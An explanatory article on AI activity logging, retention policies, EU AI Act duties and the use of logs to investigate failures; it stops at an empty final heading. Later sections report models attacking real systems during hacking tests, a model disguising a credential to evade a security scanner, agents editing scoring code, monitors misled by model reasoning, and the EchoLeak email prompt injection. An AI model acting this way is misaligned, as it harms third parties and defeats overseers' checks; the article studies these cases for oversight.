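# Deployer Telemetry: Logging AI Use for Oversight, and Why Users Distrust It

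## What is deployer telemetry?

Deployer telemetry is data that an AI system automatically records about its own operation and use, and usually sends to the organisation running it. It includes what people typed, what the system answered, which tools it used, when, and on whose account. Its main part is the activity log, a time-ordered record of the system's inputs, outputs and actions. Long before AI, engineers used the word "telemetry" for measurements sent back from a distance, and programmers now use it for any data that software emits as it runs. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, the introductory guide of a project that sets common formats for such data, uses the word in that sense.

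Two organisations are often involved in operating an AI system. The EU's AI Act, whose definitions appear in the European Commission's *Article 3*, calls them the provider and the deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. So a person at home asking ChatGPT about a rash is a user, not a deployer. An employee using an AI tool at work is also a user, and the employer is the deployer. OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself, so it fills both roles. A company that builds a product on someone else's model and puts its own name on it may also meet both definitions. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a paper on record-keeping for AI agents, leaves it to each organisation to work out which role it has.

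### Who holds which log

Suppose a bank builds a customer-service chatbot on OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to OpenAI's models. When a customer asks about a missed payment, the bank's software looks up the account, adds instructions and sends the bundle to OpenAI, whose model writes the reply. The bank can log the whole exchange, including the login, the account lookup, the customer's words and the answer. OpenAI receives only the bundle. By default, it generates "abuse monitoring logs" for API traffic and keeps them for up to 30 days. These may contain the prompts and responses, along with the outputs of classifiers, programs that score text for signs of misuse. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), where a customer might look for an explanation, excludes content that OpenAI handles for business clients.

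*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes how this split complicates an investigation. The company that supplies the model sees only what passes through its API, so it cannot see the tools or anything the agent does in the outside world. A police force or a website's abuse team can watch the agent misbehave but cannot see the account behind it. The paper proposes that the outside investigators plant distinctive text where the agent will read it, then ask the model supplier to search its logs from a narrow time window for that text.

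A coding agent used at work can send data to the company running the model and, separately, to the employer. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, runs on the developer's own machine, where it reads files, runs commands and edits code. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, it sends all prompts and model outputs over the network because the model runs elsewhere. The employer can also turn on a separate export, which goes to the employer's own server and not to Anthropic. Anthropic's monitoring guide says that when developers sign in with a Claude account, each event in the export includes an email address and account identifier, so the employer can link commands and file edits to a named person. By default, the export includes the length of each prompt but not its text. An administrator can add the text with one setting and the full conversation history with another.

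Even without prompt text, the employer gets a lot of information. The default measurements include lines of code added and removed, how often the developer accepted or rejected the agent's edits, and active time, counted separately for the developer's keyboard use and the agent's work.

### Metadata, content and derived data

Those measurements are metadata, which is data about an interaction, such as the time, the account, the model version or the tool called. Content is the prompts, replies, files and web pages that make up the interaction itself. Technical standards treat the two differently. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a list of standard fields for agent logs, requires the operation name, recommends token counts (a measure of how much text the model handled), and makes messages opt-in, warning that they probably contain personal data. *PegasusAI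 Studio* (2026) describes a working platform for scientific computing that makes a similar distinction. The platform always sends usage metrics for each user to the facility, but sends prompt text only for users who have opted in. If the software cannot read a user's setting, it assumes no consent.

Derived data is whatever an organisation computes from the other two kinds, such as a risk score, a summary of a conversation, or a guess at the user's age. People tend to forget this kind, perhaps because they never typed it. It can also be wrong even when the transcript it is computed from is accurate. For example, a system might correctly record a novelist's questions about poison but assign them a risk score that is much too high.

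### The life of a log record

How much a log captures about an event depends on where engineers put the recording code. *AgentSpy* (2026) points out that the logs agents keep about themselves record nothing smaller than a single action, so if an agent runs a script, the log shows that the script ran but not which files it opened. These logs also contain only what the agent reports, which makes them poor evidence about an agent that is not cooperating. *AgentSpy* instead records system calls and network traffic from outside the agent, which gives better evidence but also captures more of any private material the agent's programs touch.

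Automated flagging comes next, with classifiers scoring the traffic. They miss some misuse if they look at one request at a time. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a policy in force since June 2026 for its most capable models, gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Detecting this pattern requires keeping the requests and comparing them. Anthropic therefore holds prompts and outputs from these models for 30 days, even for many customers who otherwise have zero data retention, meaning that the provider does not store their prompts and outputs after processing.

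Under the same policy, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations by default. A small set of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for instance after a flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

A record's retention period is how long it is kept, which varies with the kind of record. For consumer accounts, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives a limit of two years for chats that its systems flag as breaking its rules and seven years for the scores those systems assign. If Anthropic used both limits in full, it would keep the scores for five years after deleting the chat, and during that time nobody could reread the chat to check whether the scores were fair. The law can also set a minimum. The AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides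 otherwise.

OpenAI's policy allows it to share user data with contractors, government authorities, the administrators of a workplace account (who may read its content), and a successor company after a sale or bankruptcy. In some cases it can share data with authorities without a court order. It also reserves the right to share data, within the law, when it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can receive alerts about serious safety concerns.

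Deletion is the last stage, and it is not always complete. When a user deletes a chat, Anthropic removes it from the visible history at once and from its back-end storage within 30 days. Anthropic and OpenAI both make exceptions for legal duties and for breaches of their rules. If the user had allowed training on the chat, deleting it does not remove it from models that Anthropic has already trained. OpenAI keeps a record of the deletion request so that it can prove it complied.

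### A worked example: booking a trip

Suppose a traveller in Manchester asks an agent to book a flight to Houston on 03/04, returning a week later, with kosher meals and a hotel within walking distance of a particular cancer hospital. The traveller wants one ticket for 3 April, but the agent buys two non-refundable outbound tickets for 4 March.

A post-hoc audit examines records after an event to establish what happened and who or what was responsible. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the possible causes of an incident into three groups. System factors lie in the agent's training and design. In this case, the code around the model may have sent a purchase again after a time-out. Contextual factors come from the task and its surroundings, such as an ambiguous date or a web page with hidden instructions for the agent. Cognitive errors are failures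 to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, such as reading a British date the American way. Ezell and colleagues then match each kind of record to the causes it can reveal. The table applies their approach to the Houston trip and adds what someone profiling the traveller could learn from each field.

| Logged field | Value to an investigator | Value to a profiler |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller's request | The ambiguous date | Probable illness, religion, destination |
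| The operator's standing instructions | Whether they fixed a date format | Almost none |
| Web pages the agent read | Any hidden instructions | Hotels and prices the traveller considered |
| The model's written reasoning | The step where 03/04 became 4 March | The agent's own guesses about the traveller |
| Tool calls, replies and error codes | Whether a time-out caused the second purchase | Passport and payment details |
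| Basket contents before, during and after | When the second ticket appeared | Spending and companions |
| Time, location, user and session identifiers | The order of events | Home area, absences, links to other trips |
| Model version and settings | The means to rerun the failure | None |

Two of the eight rows are harmless to the traveller. The other six are useful to both readers, and some of the most informative evidence is also the most private. Ezell and colleagues list the model's written reasoning as useful for all three groups of causes, though they concede that it does not always match the process that produced the action. An agent might also write in its reasoning that the user is probably a patient.

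Redaction is of limited help because whoever designs the log cannot know in advance which details an investigator will need. Investigating the duplicate ticket does not require the hospital's name, but if the agent had booked a hotel on the wrong side of Houston, that name would be the first thing to check. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers and deployers to store complete logs by default for an initial period, with anonymised identifiers, and to share redacted versions in routine incident reports. They suggest longer storage for riskier settings, such as an agent that can make online purchases from a user's account.

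The central difficulty with deployer telemetry is that the same records that provide evidence for oversight also expose users. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, treat this as a paradox, because the logging that makes an agent accountable may also be surveillance, and other people with access to the data may use it for new purposes. Their article reports on a three-day workshop of thirty experts, so it offers informed opinion about the risk but does not measure how often it occurs.

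The overlap is only partial, though. An investigator of the Houston booking needs one session in great detail, while a profiler would rather have a little about every trip the traveller ever took. An organisation could in principle help the investigator and frustrate the profiler by making sessions hard to link. But that would also make some deliberate misuse harder to detect, because best-of-N jailbreaking only becomes visible when someone links requests together.

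### Secondary use, profiling, chilling and deterrence

Secondary use means using data for a purpose other than the one an organisation collected it for. If the travel company kept the Houston log to settle refund disputes and later mined it to sell insurance, that would be secondary use, even if the traveller had agreed to it in the terms.

Profiling means combining records about a person to infer their traits or score them. The ICO's *What is automated individual decision-making and profiling?* quotes the legal definition from UK data-protection law, which covers automated processing that evaluates things like someone's health, economic situation or performance at work. A manager who reads a year of an employee's chats and forms a view of them does much the same thing manually.

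The other two terms concern what people do when they know about the log. A chilling effect occurs when people refrain from lawful activity because they fear consequences from being observed. For example, the traveller doesn't mention the hospital and ends up with a worse hotel. Deterrence of misuse is the same reaction in someone with bad intentions, as when a thief decides not to use the agent with a stolen card. The same notice could produce both effects, so a fall in use after a company announces monitoring is ambiguous until someone finds out which uses fell.

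Distrust is an attitude, so researchers can measure it by asking people. A chilling effect is a change in behaviour, and to show one they need to observe what people do with and without monitoring, ideally in an experiment. Either can occur without the other. An employee may resent the log but keep using the tool because the job requires it, while someone with no strong opinion about privacy stops asking about symptoms. Survey questions such as "would you use it less if...?" fall between the two, since they collect people's predictions about their own behaviour. Usage logs are incomplete evidence of a chilling effect because they don't record the questions people decide not to type.

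### Why compare AI with cars

Evidence about AI logging is recent, but people have decades of experience with cars that record data. A car's event data recorder saves only a few seconds of technical data around a crash. Carmakers also sent insurers a broader range of driving data, which was used for usage-based insurance, where prices depend partly on recorded driving behaviour. Comparing the two cases lets us ask whether people object to recording itself, or to how much is recorded and who gets to see it.

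The comparison has weak points. A crash is a sudden physical event that can trigger a recorder, but an AI system's bad advice may do harm months later, with nothing in the meantime to show which records to save. Conversations also reveal far more than braking data, which only suggests how a person drives. A month of them may cover a diagnosis, a debt and a failing marriage in the user's own words. Finally, a driver who brakes more gently because of a recorder is probably safer, but a patient who withholds a symptom from a medical chatbot because the conversation is logged is likely to get a worse answer.

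## What must be logged, and what do AI companies keep?

The EU's AI Act will require logging for some AI systems, but no earlier than December 2027. Until then, AI companies mostly set their own policies on how long they keep people's chats.

### What the AI Act requires

The Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems, which come in two groups. The first is stand-alone systems used in certain fields. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among these fields. The second is AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Software that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk, while a chatbot that helps someone plan dinner is not, even if both run on the same model.

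Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The records must help people spot situations in which a system may become dangerous or has changed substantially. They must also help the provider monitor the system after sale and the deployer monitor it during use.

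Beyond that, the Act mostly leaves open which specific data to record, as the appliedAI Institute points out in its guidance on record-keeping. Article 12 alone doesn't settle, for example, whether a hiring tool's log must hold every applicant's full CV or only a reference number, a score and the model version.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a police database. Logs for these systems must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who checked the result. They need not include the faces of most passers-by, since those don't produce a match.

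Article 19, reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, requires providers to keep the logs, and Article 26(6), on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires the same of deployers. The retention period must suit the system's purpose and be at least six months. Financial institutions keep their logs with the records that financial-services law already requires. Deployers can also use the logs to help meet their separate duties to monitor the system and report serious incidents.

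Each duty covers only logs under the organisation's own control. If an employer runs a hiring tool on its own servers, the employer probably holds the logs and has to keep them. If the vendor hosts the tool, the vendor may hold all of them. This limit avoids duplicate copies of applicants' data, but it also means the company whose product is under suspicion could hold all the evidence.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2027 for those built into regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for built-in ones. Its preamble cites late technical standards, delays in setting up national authorities, and a compliance burden "heavier than expected". According to the law firm Cooley, the Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026,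 six days before the first of the original dates.

If a system is on the market before the new date, the rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. A hiring tool launched in the autumn of 2027 and never significantly redesigned could therefore stay outside the logging rules indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

The Omnibus also lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, order a company to keep any data the Office considers necessary to check compliance. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the systems the Office supervises include those a company builds on its own general-purpose model, a description that fits ChatGPT. So OpenAI might have to keep records that it would delete under its own policy. The Office may use the data it collects only to enforce the Act. Articles 12, 19 and 26 set no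 such limit on ordinary logs, so data-protection law governs their use for other purposes.

### How data-protection law pulls the other way

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an organisation collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation) and keep that data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires (storage limitation). Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, notes in the study *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026) that companies must be able to justify their retention periods under the storage-limitation principle. Christakis adds that storing chats for a very long time creates its own risks, even if nobody trains a model on them.

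The AI Act explicitly makes an exception to its six-month minimum where data-protection law provides otherwise, but it does not specify when that would happen. The minimum probably does not permit a company to store everything for six months. The employer with the hiring tool would still have to justify logging full CVs when reference numbers might be enough, and would have to justify keeping the log at all after six months.

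A rejected applicant might bring a discrimination claim in the eighth month, and their lawyer would then want to know exactly what the tool had read. But neither law specifies how long beyond six months the employer should keep the logs. One requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", and the other a period no longer than necessary. The logging duties have not started, so no regulator has yet had to enforce both laws together.

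### What chatbots keep from consumers

Two studies compare what AI companies tell consumers about how they handle chats. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) summarises the earlier one, led by the privacy researcher Jennifer King. King's team read 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, including privacy policies and guidance users can reach from the chat window. Using a method based on California's consumer privacy law, they asked whether each company trains on chats, what personal data it collects for training, and what choice users have. All six companies train on consumer chats by default. Some keep the data indefinitely, and some offer no way to opt out.

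Christakis compared the policies, settings screens and help pages of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek as they stood between 1 and 23 February 2026. The study excludes business accounts, API access and users under 18. Christakis concludes in the summary that every major provider trains on consumer chats by default, but in the comparison is more cautious about DeepSeek, whose policy mentions training and a right to opt out without making the default clear.

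Neither study audited what the companies do with the data. A company might do less or more than its policy allows, and someone reading the policy could not tell.

The table compares three of the services. The Claude and Gemini entries give the terms recorded in Christakis's study. The ChatGPT entries draw on that study, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, and a help page on how OpenAI handles consumer data.

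| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Back-end storage for up to five years with training on, 30 days with it off | Saved with "Keep Activity" on; up to 72 hours with it off |
| Flagged or human-reviewed chats | No separate period stated | Two years for flagged chats, seven for their risk scores | Three years for reviewed chats, even if the user deletes the original |
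| Cost of opting out of training | None | No loss of features | Loss of saved chat history |
| What the company may still train on | Conversations the user rates with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Flagged chats, for safety models | Chats on which the user sends feedback |
| Why people may read chats | Abuse, support, legal matters, training | Safety, security incidents, training if settings allow | Safety, feedback, improving models |

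The training switch affects different things at each company. At Google, it also controls chat history, so someone with an ongoing conversation about a health problem has to choose between keeping the thread and keeping it out of training. At Anthropic, leaving training on extends back-end retention from 30 days to five years, unless the user deletes the chat. Anthropic began training on consumer chats by default in September 2025. Before that, it used them only when people sent feedback.

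Users lose nothing by opting out of training with OpenAI's switch, but they can easily override it by accident. If a user who has opted out clicks thumbs-down on a bad answer about their medication, they may give OpenAI the whole conversation for training. Christakis found the same rule at xAI, the company behind Grok.

All three services also offer a temporary or incognito chat that isn't used for training, though the company may still store it. OpenAI, for example, may keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

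According to Christakis, Anthropic stores Claude's risk scores for a long time so it can check whether a classifier's flagging rate changes over the years. Monthly totals might work almost as well, without a record for each conversation.

Google keeps copies of human-reviewed chats for three years, and users can't delete them. It disconnects each chat from the user's account before the review, which gives some protection, but a conversation that mentions a workplace, a rare illness and a daughter's name may still identify the user.

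Microsoft's Copilot is harder to compare, both for researchers and for ordinary users. Christakis left it out because Microsoft builds it so deeply into Windows and its office software that the chatbot's own policy covers only part of how Microsoft handles user data. Stanford HAI includes Copilot among the services that train on chats by default, and reports that Microsoft collects data from under-18s but does not use it to build language models. Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon also routinely combine chats with data from their other products, such as searches and purchases.

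To illustrate the risk of combining data, King describes someone who asks a chatbot for low-sugar recipes. The company's systems label the person as having a health problem, the person sees advertisements for medicines, and the label eventually reaches an insurer. The example is hypothetical, and the Stanford summary documents no such case. But the first step, the labeling, is easy to believe because it needs only one inference from one request.

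Christakis reports that in February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans. Personalisation is on by default, and it draws on past chats if ChatGPT's memory feature is also on. OpenAI states that it does not share conversations with advertisers. It can still personalise advertisements by choosing them itself.

### What users could not find out

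A user who reads every document can learn that people may read their chats, but not whether anyone has read a particular one. All five services in Christakis's study reserve the right to have people review chats, and they rarely specify what triggers a review. OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek give no separate retention period for chats that people have reviewed. Users typically can't find out which contractors see the full text and which see only a redacted version.

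Companies use vague phrases like "improve the model" to cover training new models, building misuse detectors and compiling ordinary product statistics. A user who opts out may not know which of these has stopped. Since January 2026, X's terms of service have given the company a licence to use prompts and outputs "for any purpose", which appears to undercut the opt-out in Grok's settings.

Christakis praises Gemini as the only service whose interface directly warns users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. However, the quoted warning comes from a support page, Google's Gemini Apps Privacy Hub, and OpenAI's help page on consumer data gives almost the same advice. Google may therefore differ less from its rivals than the study suggests, and neither warning is much help to users who never open these pages.

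The Stanford team also found that the policies lacked essential information about the companies' practices. It recommends that companies filter out personal information by default and train on chats only if users opt in.

### Business and API accounts

Organisations get better terms than individuals. OpenAI does not train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces, or from its API, unless the organisation opts in. So a hospital manager drafting a memo in one of these workspaces may have more protection than a patient at home asking ChatGPT about a lump.

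However, the protection belongs to the organisation rather than the individual user. OpenAI had earlier told customers on its Team plan that each user controlled whether their own conversations were kept. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy*, a record of changes to OpenAI's terms, reports that a revision in May 2026 gave this control to workspace administrators, who can view, export and delete any conversation in the workspace. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI also reserved the right to keep deleted conversations beyond 30 days if reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people.

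For API customers, the 30-day abuse-monitoring logs are only the default, and some features store more. According to its page on retention for each API feature, OpenAI keeps saved conversations, uploaded files and data from its agents service until the customer deletes them.

Thirty days is also much shorter than the AI Act's six months. If a company builds its hiring tool on OpenAI's API, OpenAI's default logs will expire five months too early once the Act's duties begin, so the company or the employer using the tool will need to keep its own logs. OpenAI's short retention policy does not relieve anyone else of their duties under the Act.

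### Zero data retention for the strongest models

OpenAI offers zero data retention only to customers it approves, and those customers take responsibility for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's agents service is not eligible. Whatever the customer's settings, OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected ones for manual review. Zero data retention also applies only to content, while account details, billing records and usage statistics fall into a separate category.

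In 2026, the companies' most capable models made this arrangement harder to maintain. Anthropic's 30-day rule, as published in June, did not allow a business to have zero data retention in any workspace with access to the models it covered. The rule also applied to those models on other companies' clouds. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, blocked requests to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from customers who had not agreed to share data with the provider.

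Anthropic promised not to train new Claude models on this data or use it for any purpose unrelated to safety. Some customers were unimpressed. In lebovic's discussion thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, one programmer complained that the policy's exceptions let Anthropic hold data for as long as it wants, and that for a coding agent "all traffic" means practically the whole codebase. The first complaint is slightly overstated, since the policy allows longer storage only for safety investigations and legal duties, though Anthropic decides what to investigate.

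In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026), OpenAI also acknowledged that some misuse is visible only across many requests, but it took a different approach. Its existing checks for customers with zero data retention looked at each request alone. The new system, Private Safety Processing, automatically compares related requests while the content stays on servers the customer controls. If it detects a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert, but not the text. The customer receives the full alert and can choose to share the text, for instance to appeal against a suspension.

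The terms give OpenAI considerable room to depart from this. OpenAI can make particular models ineligible for zero data retention for particular customers if it tells them in writing. It can then keep their content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, which human reviewers can't access "unless required by applicable law", so OpenAI could apparently open the logs if it had to. Where OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can also keep content that its classifiers flag and let people read it.

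Anthropic softened its own retention rule two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, describes pushback from businesses that could not use the models with sensitive information. Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system it said would eventually give customers the privacy protections of zero data retention. Willing's headline overstates the change, because Anthropic still requires 30 days of retention for models such as Fable 5.1 unless it has expressly authorised an organisation to do without it, according to its *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*.

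OpenAI's design leaves the evidence with the customer. This works well if the customer is a hospital investigating one careless employee, because the hospital has the full alert and the text, and no outsider has to read patients' details. It works less well if the customer itself is misusing the model, because OpenAI can act on the alert but can't read the conversation behind it unless the customer hands it over.

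## Do logs reveal when an AI system goes wrong?

Logs can show what an AI system did and often help explain why, but only if they hold enough detail and somebody reads them. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered that an early version of one of its models had broken into other organisations' systems in January, although the transcript had existed for about seven months by then.

### What an investigator needs

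Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have the activity log, the system's documentation, and information about the agent's tools so that they can tell apart the three groups of causes from the Houston example: system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

The activity log should cover both the model and its scaffolding, the ordinary code that assembles an agent's prompts, runs its tools and filters its output. Scaffolding logs can reveal a system factor, such as a filter that let a malicious email through.

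System documentation can reveal causes of failure that conversation logs don't contain. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which then became excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several training changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. Someone with many transcripts could have worked out when the flattery began, but would also have needed a record of the training changes to explain it.

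Tool records mostly help with contextual factors, and ordinary activity logs omit some of the information these records should include. For example, screenshots of an agent's browser may not show whether the user agreed to a website's data policy in an earlier session.

To rerun a failure, an investigator needs the complete inputs as well as the model version and settings.

### One failure, with and without content

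In 2025, researchers found a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's work email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would follow them and reveal private information without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could not establish from public information exactly why Copilot followed the instructions.

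Suppose an attacker had used the flaw against a company and an investigator arrived a week later. The table compares what the investigator could learn from metadata alone with what a full log would add.

| Question | Metadata only | Full log |
|---|---|---|
| When did it happen, and on whose account? | Time, account and model version | The same |
| What set it off? | Copilot read some emails | The email with the hidden instructions |
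| Did the defences fail? | Perhaps whether a filter ran | What the filter received and let through |
| Why did Copilot comply? | No evidence | Possibly, whether it mistook the instructions for the user's |
| What leaked? | At most, the length of the output | The text itself, so the company knows whom to warn |
| Does the fix work? | No way to replay this attack | The investigator can replay the email against the repaired system |

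With metadata alone, an investigator might not realise there had been an attack, because the record would look much like ordinary work: an employee used Copilot, which read some email and produced some text. It is also harder to choose a repair without knowing why Copilot followed the attacker's instructions. If Copilot could not distinguish them from the user's, Microsoft would need to mark the difference more clearly, but that would probably not be enough if Copilot recognised the instructions as malicious and complied anyway.

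Some failures can be diagnosed from much less data. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that gives generic advice whenever a limit on database requests stops it from seeing the customer's orders. Tool calls and error codes would reveal this even if the logs left out everything customers wrote. An organisation that keeps only metadata can therefore diagnose many breakdowns, but it will struggle with failures that depend on what a text meant.

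### How the Claude incidents came to light

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search this prompted. On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April.

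In each incident, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking test in which the model must break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve hidden text. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

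Anthropic at first reached only two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Without the transcripts, these break-ins might never have been discovered. But Anthropic checked the transcripts only because another company had announced a similar problem, and it acknowledged that monitoring the logs live or reviewing them more thoroughly would have helped.

Anthropic's first search also missed a set of transcripts, which the company found in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The set included the January incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the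 same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

Anthropic could search this widely without intruding on outside users' privacy because the transcripts came from its own tests, training runs and other internal work. Searching 481 million customer conversations would intrude on privacy much more, and we cannot tell from the Claude incidents whether it would find enough to justify the intrusion.

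### What the transcripts showed about intent

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. Claude had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning, and Anthropic assumed Claude believed this. By September, Anthropic had changed its assessment and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

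Experiments on the transcripts led to the change. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be evidence of real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly acknowledged such evidence only three times, in about 1% of its actions. So the model could recognise a real system when it saw the evidence in isolation, but rarely did so during its task.

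Anthropic also rewound the transcript to points before the attack, added clearer signs that the internet was real, and let the model continue. At one of these points, Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, roughly as often as before. When Anthropic inserted a clear statement that the machine was on the public internet, Mythos 5 stopped trying to upload the package by its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

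Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two kinds of misalignment, biased reasoning that interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing and recklessness in pursuing the task. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence. It is less clear whether Mythos 5 in some sense knew better, because tools for reading its internal activity gave only weak evidence. Anthropic was investigating its own product, so METR's separate investigation is meant to provide a check.

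These experiments required the complete transcript and a working copy of the model. Anthropic might have learned from metadata that Mythos 5 uploaded a package, but it could not have tested why the model did so. Even with the full transcript, Anthropic reached the wrong conclusion while it relied on the model's own account.

### Monitoring agents as they work

AI companies also monitor agents while they work, because searching logs months later can explain an incident but cannot prevent it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work alone for long periods. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access to the model and monitored what it did. The model soon behaved in ways that the tests before its internal release had missed. In one case, it disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner, and this purpose was explicit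 in its written reasoning.

OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and built a monitor that follows the whole task, since each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to a result the user would never approve. The monitor can pause the work and prompt the user to review it. OpenAI then restored limited access.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because a replayed model does not always misbehave in the same way and OpenAI rated the severity of the misses itself. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command timed out before doing anything, but if it had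 worked, the severity would have depended on what else was running.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the several stages of the company's internal monitoring as of October 2026. Probes look for warning signs in the model's internal activity. In other stages, a model reviews behaviour and an agent investigates it. People handle the response. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that two outside researchers tested the July version of the system for three weeks and found several new vulnerabilities.

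Like the Claude tests, this monitoring covered OpenAI's own use of AI, not its customers' use. Staff had reason to expect it, and the company could interrupt an agent without cutting off a paying customer. Monitoring that tries to identify dangerous users raises different problems, which the next section covers.

Monitors can also make the mistake that Anthropic made in July. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the Claude incidents. Monitors that block actions live caught this kind of behaviour reliably, but those that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated and posing no risk to anyone.

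### Correcting misleading test scores

Logs can also reveal that a test was wrong about an AI system. Most tests of agents record only whether the agent passed or failed. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that this hides both overestimates and underestimates of an agent's ability. Researchers reading logs have found agents that looked up the answers to hacking challenges in blog posts, and others that edited the scoring code to report success. They have also found capable agents that failed because a tool was missing or the marking was too strict.

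Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers while following a company policy. They measured the proportion of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all five of five attempts. This is demanding, because an agent that succeeds on 90% of its attempts at a task has only about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of succeeding on all five.

The researchers started with tasks that almost every agent failed, and tasks on which the more capable agents did worse. They then used language models to assess from the logs whether each answer deserved to pass, without giving the models the official result. They checked the findings by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the policy the agent had to follow. Another eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and the other eight had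 errors in the database or the marking. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, the average score across 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

These averages imply that the models scored under 2% on the faulty half. Removing that half would have roughly doubled the average even if the tasks had been fair. The evidence that they were unfair comes from the logs, which show that the agents were often following the policy correctly when the test marked them wrong.

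The logs also revealed a weakness that wasn't visible in the scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushed the agent to break the rules, for instance by giving an unjustified refund. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in, which would matter to an airline choosing between them.

One objection to using language models to read logs is that they make mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out a long task, and that people can check a sample of the results. This is reasonable for a faulty airline database, though less reassuring when the log contains a persuasive but mistaken argument, as the Mythos 5 transcript did.

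### What logs miss

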